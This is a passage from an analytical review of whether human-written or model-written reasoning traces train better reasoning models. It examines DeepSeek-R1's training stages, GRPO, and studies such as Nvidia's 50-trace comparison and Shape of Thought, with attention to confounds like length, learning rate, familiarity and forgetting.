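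Across their experiments, accuracy tracked the number of distinct solutions far more closely than the number of traces. Keeping all the duplicates gave about the same accuracy as removing them but required much more training. For LLaMA-7B, going from one sample per question to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions only from 1.17 to 5.25. Pooling samples from several models worked better, giving about 13 distinct solutions per question and raising LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%. Part of that gain is distillation, because some of the pooled traces came from models almost twice as large, and the strongest model in the pool, LLaMA2-13B, gained much less (from 50.0% to 55.4%).

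Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, one of the settings that had made STaR's models worse. They don't discuss why their results differed. Their check on every calculation may have helped, since it would have removed many of the correct answers reached through faulty reasoning that Zelikman and colleagues described. It may also have helped that their models had already been trained on several thousand human solutions.

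These results don't show that model-written solutions are better than human ones, because every model in the right-hand column of accuracies was also trained on the human solutions, with extra text added for each question. The model that wrote the extra text had itself learned to do so from people.

### DeepSeek-R1: from rewards alone to edited traces

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further in January 2025 and left human solutions out of the first stage. Its revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), includes the supplement to the Nature version and describes in unusual detail where the model's traces came from. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and is far larger than those in most research on this subject.

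The first-stage model, R1-Zero, started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base. Its instructions were only to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. At every training step it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and a rule-based program checked the answers and the format. Over 10,400 steps that comes to about 5.3 million attempts. The algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), gives attempt i out of a group the weight

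$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO therefore gives each right attempt a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, whereas rejection sampling would give them 1 and 0. This means GRPO also learns from wrong attempts, but only when at least one attempt in the group is right. If all 16 fail, their rewards are identical and provide no training signal, which happens 85% of the time on a problem with a 1% success rate.

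R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes its traces as hard to read and prone to mixing English and Chinese within a single response. The mixing probably arose because the base model was trained mostly on text in those two languages. The reward did not encourage readability or the use of a single language.

#### What the human annotators did

DeepSeek next built a small "cold-start" set of a few thousand long traces, used to fine-tune the base model before a second round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an April 2025 study of R1's behaviour, reports that the set included R1-Zero traces that people had filtered and corrected, but that its exact composition was then unknown outside DeepSeek.

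The revised account gives most of the missing details. DeepSeek collected thousands of varied questions and sampled several R1-Zero traces for each at a temperature of 1.0. Programs kept traces with a correct answer and a readable format, and removed those that were repetitive or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then used these as examples to rewrite more traces in the same style, and people checked its output. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, also translated each trace into the language of its question and wrote a clean summary after it. For very easy questions such as 1 + 2, V3 wrote short traces from scratch.

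The reasoning in these traces was thus mostly the model's, while people chose the voice. DeepSeek says it did this for the product, because users find a trace more engaging when it sounds like someone thinking in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns, and R1 more often writes "I". The company adds that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects DeepSeek's engineering and not human-like intelligence. The chatty manner of R1's traces therefore may not show how models naturally reason.

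#### The large set, and what each stage did

After the cold start, DeepSeek ran a round of reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered accuracy. DeepSeek then used the resulting model for rejection sampling. It sampled several traces per question, kept the correct ones, and dropped those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. When a simple rule was not enough to check an answer, it used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the answer with a reference. This produced about 600,000 reasoning traces, and the mathematics traces average 6,094 tokens. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, then ran a final round of reinforcement learning.

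| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| After SFT on the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and IF-Eval tests instruction-following. The second row is worse than the first on everything except instruction-following, and DeepSeek attributes the lower scores to the small cold-start set. The second row shows the base model after it imitated a few thousand edited traces, not R1-Zero after further training. The base model started at 15.6% on AIME, so this small amount of imitation took it most of the way to R1-Zero's score, but the compute-intensive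 search for good traces had already been done.

In the last row, R1 beats R1-Zero by 1.9 points on AIME, about half a problem out of 30, but trails it by 9.3 points on CNMO and 4.3 on GPQA Diamond. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes an earlier wording of the R1 report, which said that cold-start data designed "with human priors" gave better performance than R1-Zero. That is true of instruction-following, coding and general chat, but the stage-by-stage scores on hard mathematics and science are mixed at best. Because each stage changed several things at once, we can't determine from these scores whether readable traces or something else lowered accuracy.

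Press coverage tended to conflate R1-Zero and R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported that DeepSeek rewarded R1 for right answers and did not teach it to follow human-selected examples of reasoning. This is true of R1-Zero, but R1's training began with traces that people had selected and partly rewritten.

### Why developers moved away from human traces

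DeepSeek gives several reasons. The most practical comes from the earlier account in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, which says the company's previous work had relied on supervised data that are "time-intensive to gather". The later account adds that human traces introduce cognitive biases, that a model which copies people is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars", and that human solutions often omit explicit reflection and checking.

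The argument from cost is strong. At Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, 600,000 human-written traces would cost about $67 million if each took an hour, and a 6,000-token trace would probably take longer. Published solutions also support the argument from omission.

The claim that human traces limit how good a model can become is a hypothesis. DeepSeek calls it one at the start of its paper, but later writes that the work "demonstrates" that SFT on human responses may hold a model back. The paper's comparison of stages doesn't test this, because it doesn't include a run in which the same base model trains on human-written traces before the same reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also learned from human reasoning, since its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on web pages and e-books with a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek credits this exposure with enabling the model to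 produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of those web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from another company's traces by accident.

At an OpenAI forum event on 3 October 2024, the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo explained the approach behind o1. In 2021 he had asked GPT-3 to think step by step through small word problems, which worked some of the time but was not robust and could not keep the model thinking for long. Training on longer human thought was not much of an option, he said, because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere." OpenAI instead let the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. The company's announcement of o1 also credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to recognise its mistakes and change its approach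 when one isn't working.

This claim is about the supply of human thinking, not its quality. Parascandolo did not say that human thinking would be bad to learn from if there were enough of it, or whether OpenAI had used any at the start. When an audience member asked if the improvement might come from the training data, he answered that the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm.

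### Who can train on whose traces

People can use a reasoning trace as a training target only if they can read it. When o1 was released, Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that even developers could not see its reasoning tokens. They could collect its final answers but not the reasoning that led to them.

DeepSeek's open release of R1 and its traces has shaped what researchers study. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) lists four public collections of traces from large reasoning models for smaller models to imitate: s1K, OpenThoughts, Bespoke-Stratos and Sky-T1. They range from 1,000 examples in s1K to 1.2 million in one version of OpenThoughts. The smaller models usually have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and training often truncates traces longer than 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

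Hwang and colleagues also tested a cruder filter that ignores what a trace says. They removed a stretch from the middle of long traces, which cut about 20% of all tokens in the dataset. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the shortened s1K traces averaged 75.2% on three benchmarks, against 73.5% with the full ones. Nearly all of that difference comes from AIME 2024, where the scores correspond to 62 correct answers out of 90 instead of 58, so it could easily be noise. Models with 8 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 100,000 OpenThoughts examples, improved by 1.7 and 1.1 points. The gains are small, but the models did at least as well on average without a fifth of the text, even though the cuts often fell in the middle of an argument.

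## Which kind trains a better model when the two are compared directly?

A direct comparison trains two copies of one model on the same problems, one with human-written traces and the other with model-written traces. In both mathematics and programming, the copy trained on model-written traces has usually scored higher, by about two to twenty percentage points. In all of these experiments, though, the two sets of traces also differed in other ways, such as length or format, and some of those differences may matter more than who wrote the traces.

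### One solution per problem

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), an early large test from Google DeepMind, found that PaLM 2 models did better on both math and programming problems after training on their own correct solutions than after fine-tuning on human ones. The method, called ReST-EM, was repeated rejection sampling. The training problems were 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from the APPS dataset. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions to every math problem, and at most 10 correct solutions per problem went into the training set. After three rounds the largest model solved 41.9% of the MATH test problems. On APPS, nearly all of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered the scores.

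Singh and colleagues admit that this comparison is "not entirely fair", because the model supplied up to ten solutions per problem and the human authors usually one. So they ran a stricter comparison on the roughly 5,000 MATH problems for which they had at least one correct model solution. They trained one copy of the model on the human solution to each problem and another on one randomly chosen model solution. The copy trained on model solutions still performed better. Solutions written by the large PaLM 2 model also trained a smaller PaLM 2 model better than human solutions did, even though the human set covered more problems.

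The stricter comparison appears only as bars in a chart, and each bar seems to show a single run. In another experiment, accuracy fell slightly when the team increased the training questions from 2,000 to 4,000. The team attributed this to variation between runs, which it lacked the resources to measure. The design also leaves out the roughly one-third of problems for which the team had no correct model solution, where human solutions ought to be most useful.

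### Problems the model cannot yet solve

In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 4,428 olympiad problems that had human solutions and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only on those it solved in fewer than a quarter of 16 attempts. Fine-tuning on the raw human solutions gave much lower accuracy than fine-tuning on traces the model had written itself, some of them with part of the human solution as a hint. The gap persisted after reinforcement learning. The human solutions still helped as hints, since the model that had received them finished reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than one that had trained only on its own unaided successes. Wu and colleagues report these accuracies in charts without exact figures.

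Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026), in *Third Eye*, found what looks like a very large gap between training on a model's own solutions and training on reference solutions. They had Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B attempt grade-school math and short Python tasks, had each model retry the ones it had failed, and trained it on the retries that passed an automatic check. In a control experiment, they replaced the models' own solutions with the datasets' reference solutions to the same problems. The models scored 11.56 points lower with the reference solutions (95% interval 8.64 to 14.45), averaged over the trained task, a related task and a test of general knowledge.

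Dutta and colleagues warn against concluding that correct reference solutions are inferior in themselves, and the details of the training support them. The reference solutions contained 41 to 61% as many tokens, so the models had less text to learn from and afterwards wrote shorter answers. Each update used two problems, and the model saw each solution 200 times. After training on reference programs, Llama's rate of syntax errors rose from 1.66% to 18.55%. Imitating working code does not teach a model to make syntax errors, so something else about this training must have disrupted it, perhaps the repetition of text in an unfamiliar format.

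### Nvidia's four versions of fifty solutions

Length is less likely to explain the best-known result against human traces. In *Is Human-Written Data Enough?*, a workshop abstract, Du, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a few dozen examples can turn an ordinary pretrained model into a reasoning model. The full paper, *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, describes 50 problems from an online competition mathematics forum, mostly at or above AIME level. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on 256 recent competition problems with numerical answers, with 64 attempts at each.

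For the model-written set, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview attempted every problem 512 times, and the team picked one correct trace per problem. These traces averaged about 3,400 tokens. For the human set, the team recruited former mathematics competitors who were now students, professors and engineers, and who volunteered to write solutions. The team then revised the solutions three times, each time trying to make them more suitable for a model to learn from.

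The first version was already unusual because the volunteers had to document their thinking in great detail, and the team told them not to copy the style of models such as DeepSeek-R1. Version 2 divided each solution into phases with fixed headings, including "But wait..." for a mistake or an obstacle and "Let's try another approach" for what came next. Version 3 added a section on special cases near the start, a teaching trick the team calls "going back to the first grade". Version 4 put the steps in an order in which someone might have discovered them. A language model then edited version 4 to add self-questioning and checks, once from instructions alone and once with QwQ traces as examples.

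The team also tried a third source, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that does not normally write long chains of thought. It produced thousands of correct solutions when prompted to think aloud.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Traces | Average tokens | Pass@1 | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
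| Human, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| Version 4, model-edited from instructions | 50 | 2,591 | 7.82% | 17.97% |
| Version 4, model-edited with examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.03% | 15.62% |
| Chat model, instructions only | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.26% | 14.84% |
| Chat model, with examples | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.49% | 14.45% |

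In the last column, a problem counts as solved if the most common of the 64 answers is right. By that measure, the QwQ-trained model solved 86 of the 256 problems, and the model trained on the first human version solved 39.

None of the three revisions raised the human score. The differences between versions are too small to rank them, since 5.51% and 3.88% are about four problems apart. They also don't show that the headings or the special cases did harm. The model seems to have learned hardly anything from the human traces, since Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.38% with no further training and 20 QwQ traces in its prompt.

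With majority voting, the model trained on the first version of the human solutions matches the one trained on thousands of the chat model's traces, although its pass@1 is less than half as high. The model trained on human solutions seems to find the right answer to about as many problems, but much less reliably.

Editing by a model helped more than anything the volunteers did. The model was told to keep the original text and only insert reflection, but when its prompt included examples, it cut the average solution from 3,171 tokens to 1,367. Du and colleagues think the editing removed repetition and made the structure more uniform. The edited solutions were still only about half as good as QwQ's traces.

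### What could change in QwQ's traces without doing harm

Du and colleagues then altered the successful data one property at a time, always with 50 traces.

| QwQ traces used for training | Pass@1 | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| Wrong final answers | 21.21% | 33.59% |
| Ten most common "reasoning" phrases removed | 18.70% | 33.20% |
| Problems QwQ nearly always solves | 21.20% | 31.64% |
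| Problems QwQ rarely solves | 19.38% | 35.94% |
| 10 problems with 5 traces each | 21.19% | 33.20% |
| About 2,400 tokens each | 19.67% | 26.95% |
| About 6,000 tokens each | 23.30% | 34.77% |
| About 7,900 tokens each | 22.25% | 37.11% |

Hardly any property of the traces made much difference. Traces that ended in a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones. This is plausible because a long trace with a wrong answer can still contain thousands of tokens of sensible work. Longer traces helped somewhat, mainly under majority voting. But QwQ traces of about 2,400 tokens, shorter than any of the four human versions, still gave 19.67%, so length cannot explain why the human solutions failed.

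Deleting phrases such as "but wait" from the traces lowered the score by less than a point, which is within the noise. The checks that these phrases introduce stayed in place, so the result shows that the phrases are dispensable but is little evidence about whether traces need to include checking and backtracking.

The team also tried the reverse, adding such behaviour to the chat model's solutions. The unedited solutions had given 11.49%. Two editing prompts asked for self-verification, and the edited solutions gave 12.08% and 12.36%. A third prompt supplied a wrong attempt at the same problem and asked the editor to include three to six of its mistakes and then correct them, which gave 11.10%. Du and colleagues call the inserted reflection superficial. It was also brief, since the edits added only 130 to 190 tokens to an average solution. The experiment shows that adding a little staged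 reflection does not work, but it does not rule out a benefit from reflection in general.

These results all come from one 32-billion-parameter model. When the team trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions on the same QwQ traces, neither met the team's standard for a reasoning model, which was to clearly beat a much larger non-reasoning model.

### Human, correct and wrong traces for smaller models

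Nvidia's finding about wrong answers would be more convincing if it held with larger training sets and other models. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses both. Its main teacher, Google's chat model Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem. The team kept one with a correct final answer and one with a wrong one, where both existed, and compared these with the human solutions in MATH, GSM8K, and MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. For MBPP, a "wrong" trace is a program that runs but fails a test.

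| Student | Test | Human | Wrong synthetic | Correct synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MATH | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
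| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | 28% | 45% | 47% |

For the Gemma and Llama models, training on traces with wrong answers still gave better results than training on human solutions on all three tests. The programming results show that the pattern is not limited to mathematics. Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, has no human solutions to compare, but it shows the role of correctness more clearly. The three smallest students scored 34 to 38% after training on correct traces and 16 to 21% after training on wrong ones. Without training, but with four examples in the prompt, they scored 6 to 16%.

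The reasoning in the traces partly explains this. Chandra and colleagues examined ten correct-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from the Gemma teacher. Four of the correct-answer traces contained faulty reasoning, and six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems. One problem was to find how many four-course programmes a student can pick from six courses if English and at least one of two mathematics courses are compulsory. A trace in the correct-answer set counts the same three programmes three times and arrives at 9, which happens to be right. A trace in the wrong-answer set is arguably the better training example, because it divides the cases properly, although it miscounts two of them and arrives at 15.

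Qwen2.5-1.5B is the exception. It solved 53% of the MATH problems before any training, and on that test the human solutions beat both sets of Gemma traces by three or four points. Training on traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 54 and 55%, which was better than Gemma's traces but no better than the human ones. This is the closest human traces come to winning any of these comparisons, but the advantage is small, and the result may mostly show that a Qwen student that already does well learns little from a Gemma teacher. On MBPP, the same student gained far more from Gemma's programs than from human ones.

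#### Rewording human solutions

Chandra and colleagues suspected that human solutions work less well as training data because they are unlike anything the student would write, so they had the Gemma teacher rewrite them in its own words while keeping the logical steps. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. The larger student scored higher with reworded human solutions than with the teacher's own correct ones (34%). Rewording also improved MBPP results by 5 to 18 points, and there the teacher was told to leave each program's logic strictly unchanged. If it followed those instructions, the gains came from how the code was written rather than from what it did.

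The rewording made little measurable difference to the MATH solutions. Their perplexity under the base model fell from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 3%. The rewording may also have unintentionally changed the answer format. In the printed example, the original solution ends with the probability in question, while the reworded one adds a line beginning "Final Answer", the format the test prompt specifies. Some of the improvement may come from the student stating its answer where the checker searches for it.

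#### Adding nonsense

The same team also measured how much bad reasoning the training data can contain before the student model gets worse. They asked the teacher model for solutions in which every step used invented formulas. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3, but the flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by a cube root, and gets 9.26. The team trained Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these flawed traces and traces with correct answers.

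| Training data | MATH accuracy | Training loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Correct synthetic | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

Human solutions were clearly the least familiar to the student, as measured by starting loss, while everything the teacher wrote was about equally familiar, including the nonsense. Familiar text may make up for some bad reasoning, since a teacher-written training set that was one-quarter nonsense did about as well as entirely correct human solutions. But familiarity is not enough if the reasoning is bad throughout. As the share of nonsense rose further, accuracy fell steadily while starting loss barely changed, and training on pure nonsense left the student below the 12% it scored with no training.

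### What else differed between the two sides

The human baseline's score depends on the training settings, which favoured QwQ in Nvidia's study. Du and colleagues tried several combinations of learning rate and number of steps on the 50 QwQ traces, then used the best one for every other dataset. With a learning rate ten times higher, the QwQ traces gave only 6.52%, and with one ten times lower, 8.53%. Both are close to the human scores. Nobody has reported what the human solutions would give at a learning rate chosen for them. Tuning it might change nothing, but a gap of 14 points is hard to interpret when the wrong learning rate can lower the score by 13. Chandra and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size for Gemma-2-2B, and the three datasets stayed in the same order, with leads over the human solutions of between two and six points.

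Nvidia's student also saw each of its 50 traces 50 times, because the whole set fitted into one batch and training ran for 50 steps. It saw each of the chat model's traces only about 10 or 20 times. Repetition was the same for the human and QwQ sets, so it can't explain the gap between them by itself, but it could do more harm when the text is inconsistent. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) gives another reason for caution about results from training on repeated traces. It describes 9-billion-parameter models that trained on the same solutions either repeatedly or once. Their math scores were at first within 1.8 points of each other, but after one further round of ordinary instruction tuning, the model that had seen repeated solutions lost 9.6 points more than the other.

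The Nvidia team's explanation is that several people wrote the human solutions, each in their own style, while QwQ writes in a consistent style. Fifty examples may be too few for a student to learn what several writers have in common. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the improvement after model editing, but the team did not test it by training on one volunteer's work alone. It also would not explain the results on MATH, where the student had 7,500 human solutions.

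Teacher strength is harder to rule out as an explanation. QwQ had already been through specialised and expensive training as a reasoning model when it wrote the traces in Nvidia's comparison, whereas volunteers wrote the human ones in their spare time. *Shape of Thought* includes a fairer test, in which the student models wrote their own traces. On MATH, training on its own correct traces brought Gemma-2-2B to 19% and Llama-3.1-8B to 23%, both above the results from human solutions. Self-written traces with wrong answers gave 15% and 20%, one below the human result and one barely above it. The success of wrong traces therefore seems to depend in part on a teacher whose mistakes are better than a weak student's. However, a stronger teacher does not always help. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned markedly more from their own traces than from those of the more capable DeepSeek-R1.

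Chandra and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data and report the best test accuracy reached at any point, which favors runs whose accuracy fluctuates more. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best score is 23% with wrong traces and 19% with human ones, but the averages over the whole run are 15% and 17%. The gains on GSM8K remain clear after averaging, as do those of Gemma-2-2B on MATH. For Gemma, the team also repeated training with five random seeds and got 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for wrong traces and 22.3% for correct ones, with standard deviations below one point. Nvidia avoids the problem by reporting the final checkpoint, but gives only one score for each dataset.

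Most of the human data in these studies consists of finished solutions, which contain the omissions that *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) calls "didactic shortcuts". The example prompts in *Shape of Thought* still contain GSM8K's calculator annotations, so the human training set may have contained them too. A student model without a calculator gains nothing from learning to write these annotations.

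The student models may not have learned much mathematics from this training. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B each scored exactly the same after training on human solutions as they had before training, when prompted with four worked examples. Llama's GSM8K training used 594 examples in batches of 256, so ten passes amount to at most 30 small updates. That is enough to change how a model sets out its work, but probably not to teach it new arithmetic. If so, these experiments compare how well each kind of text brings out abilities the student already had.

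### Why did REL's traces help when Nvidia's did not?

Training on Simonds and Lau's 100 worked solutions, which began as one person's speech, nearly tripled GPT-4o mini's score on AIME problems. Training Qwen2.5-32B on Nvidia's 50 detailed human solutions produced no comparable gain. The two studies' results also differ for ordinary model traces. Nvidia found that solutions from a chat model beat human ones. Simonds and Lau found that GPT-4o mini improved much more slowly on solutions GPT-4o had written by rejection sampling and rationalization than on traces from a GPT-4o that had first learned from the human-based set. With 1,000 of those traces, it reached 21.11%.

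Part of the disagreement could be noise, since the REL test was small and may have overlapped with the training problems. The student models also differed. GPT-4o mini had already learned to follow instructions and answer questions, while Qwen2.5-32B was only pretrained and had to learn both the form of an answer and a way of reasoning from 50 texts. REL's traces probably had a more uniform style because a single annotator wrote them. They also kept some of the solver's real wrong turns, while Nvidia's human data contained no incorrect solutions.

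The most likely explanation is that humans supplied the ideas in REL's traces, but models, including GPT-4o mini itself, supplied much of the wording. In Nvidia's study, too, scores rose from 4.47% to as much as 10.03% when a model rewrote the human text, and Gemma-2-9B did best on human solutions that its teacher had reworded. If so, the two studies do not contradict each other, because human wording lowered Nvidia's scores and REL's traces contained less of it. Both teams have released their data, so this is easy to check. Training Qwen2.5-32B on REL's 100 solutions would show whether the student or the text made the difference.

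## Why do model-generated traces often train better?

Model-written traces may train better because they resemble what the student model would write. They may also spell out steps that people skip, arrange the steps more usefully, keep to one style, or be available in larger numbers. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and most experiments change more than one of the properties at a time.

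### Familiar wording

An early statement of the first explanation comes from Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B, on up to 1,000 problems from each of five datasets, with answers from people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. These are the results for Mistral, tested on the same kind of problem it trained on:

| Dataset | Human answers | GPT-4 answers | Claude 3.5 answers |
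|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| MATH, algebra only | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| ECQA (commonsense questions) | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| HumanEval (Python) | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| MBPP (Python) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |

Llama2 gained less, and almost nothing on the two programming datasets. Both student models assigned higher perplexity to the human answers than to answers from any of the language models tested. Ren and colleagues call low perplexity "familiarity" and propose that it makes a text easier to learn from.

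In a test meant to separate wording from content, GPT-4 and Claude paraphrased their own answers, and the versions were sorted into a low-perplexity and a high-perplexity set. Training on the low-perplexity set gave the better score in all 12 comparisons, sometimes only slightly. With GPT-4's algebra answers, Mistral scored 30.3% when the perplexity was 2.10 and 23.1% when it was 4.66. However, all six scores for Claude's low-perplexity set are identical to those for its original answers, so that set probably was the original answers and the high-perplexity set was the paraphrases. Paraphrasing can introduce errors and clumsy phrasing as well as unfamiliar wording, so the test doesn't cleanly separate wording from content.

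Familiarity also doesn't make up for poor reasoning. Mistral's own correct answers to the ECQA questions should be very familiar to it, but training on them gave 58.6%, almost ten points less than training on the human explanations. Ren and colleagues read these answers and found many that reached the right option without sound reasoning.

In another experiment, GPT-4 corrected the errors in Mistral's answers and changed as little else as possible. The corrected answers had an average perplexity of 2.47 for Mistral, compared with 3.81 for answers GPT-4 wrote itself. Training on the corrected answers gave better results than training on GPT-4's own answers on two datasets, worse results on two and the same result on the fifth. Extra familiarity therefore made little difference when both sets of answers were model-written and mostly correct.

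### Why unlikely tokens pull hardest

The loss function suggests why unfamiliar text might do harm. For each position, the model gives every token j in its vocabulary a raw score z_j, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

If y is the target token, the loss at that position is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The derivative of the loss is p_y − 1 with respect to the target's logit and p_j with respect to any other logit. The target's derivative is −0.1 when its probability is 0.9 and −0.99 when its probability is 0.01, so its magnitude is about ten times as large for the unlikely token.

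Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to 80 tokens of a 100-token human solution and 0.01 to the other 20. If each token's pull is one minus its probability, the 20 unlikely tokens supply 19.8 of the total pull of 27.8, or 71%. If all 100 tokens had probability 0.9, the total would be 10.

These pulls also differ in direction. When the model samples the target itself, token j is the target with probability p_j, so the average derivative for its logit is p_j − p_j = 0. The pulls from a model's own unfiltered text therefore cancel out on average, and only the selection of correct traces leaves a net pull. Human text steadily pulls the model towards human habits of notation and phrasing, whether or not they matter for the reasoning. But a model also learns new ideas through large pulls, and the loss does not distinguish a new idea from unusual notation, such as an odd way of typesetting a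 fraction.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested the argument by removing unlikely tokens from the loss. They left the human solutions as they were, but did not train the model to predict any token to which it gave a probability below 0.4. This excluded roughly 20 to 24% of the tokens. The table gives the change in accuracy after training on MATH, as a percentage of the untrained model's accuracy:

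| Student | Training text | Change on MATH | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Human solutions | −22.8% | −36.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Human solutions, unlikely tokens excluded | +7.8% | −2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Its own correct solutions | +9.1% | −1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Human solutions | −17.8% | −14.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Human solutions, unlikely tokens excluded | +6.4% | −0.3% |
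| Llama 3 8B | Its own correct solutions | +9.6% | +0.3% |

Ordinary training on human solutions made both models worse at the mathematics they were being trained to do. Both were already instruction-tuned and could do some of it, so training could damage skills they already had. Excluding a fifth of the tokens produced a gain instead, nearly as large as the one from self-written solutions, even though people had written every step. This is the best evidence that much of the advantage of self-written text comes from avoiding such damage.

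However, low perplexity did not guarantee better results. When Llama 3 reworded the human programs in MBPP, their average perplexity fell from 4.83 to 1.69. Training on the reworded programs reduced performance on other tasks less than training on the originals did, but it lowered MBPP performance by 9.6%, compared with 2.2% for the originals.

### Forgetting, and whether a model's own text prevents it

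The damage can extend to tasks outside the training data. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, Mistral solved 41.3% of GSM8K problems before training, 26.4% after training on human algebra solutions, and 55.3% after training on GPT-4's solutions to the same algebra problems. Researchers call such a loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Many attribute it to off-policy text, meaning text that the current model did not sample itself. Text that it did sample is on-policy.

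Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's outputs on the new task. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{P(y)}$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In a small image-classification network, a quadratic function of this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In their language-model experiments it explained 71%.

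They also prove that filtering a model's own samples gives the closest distribution that is always right. As before, P_old is the original model, p its success rate on the question, and P_new the distribution of its correct answers alone. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P_{\text{old}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P_{\text{new}}) + \log\frac{1}{p}$$

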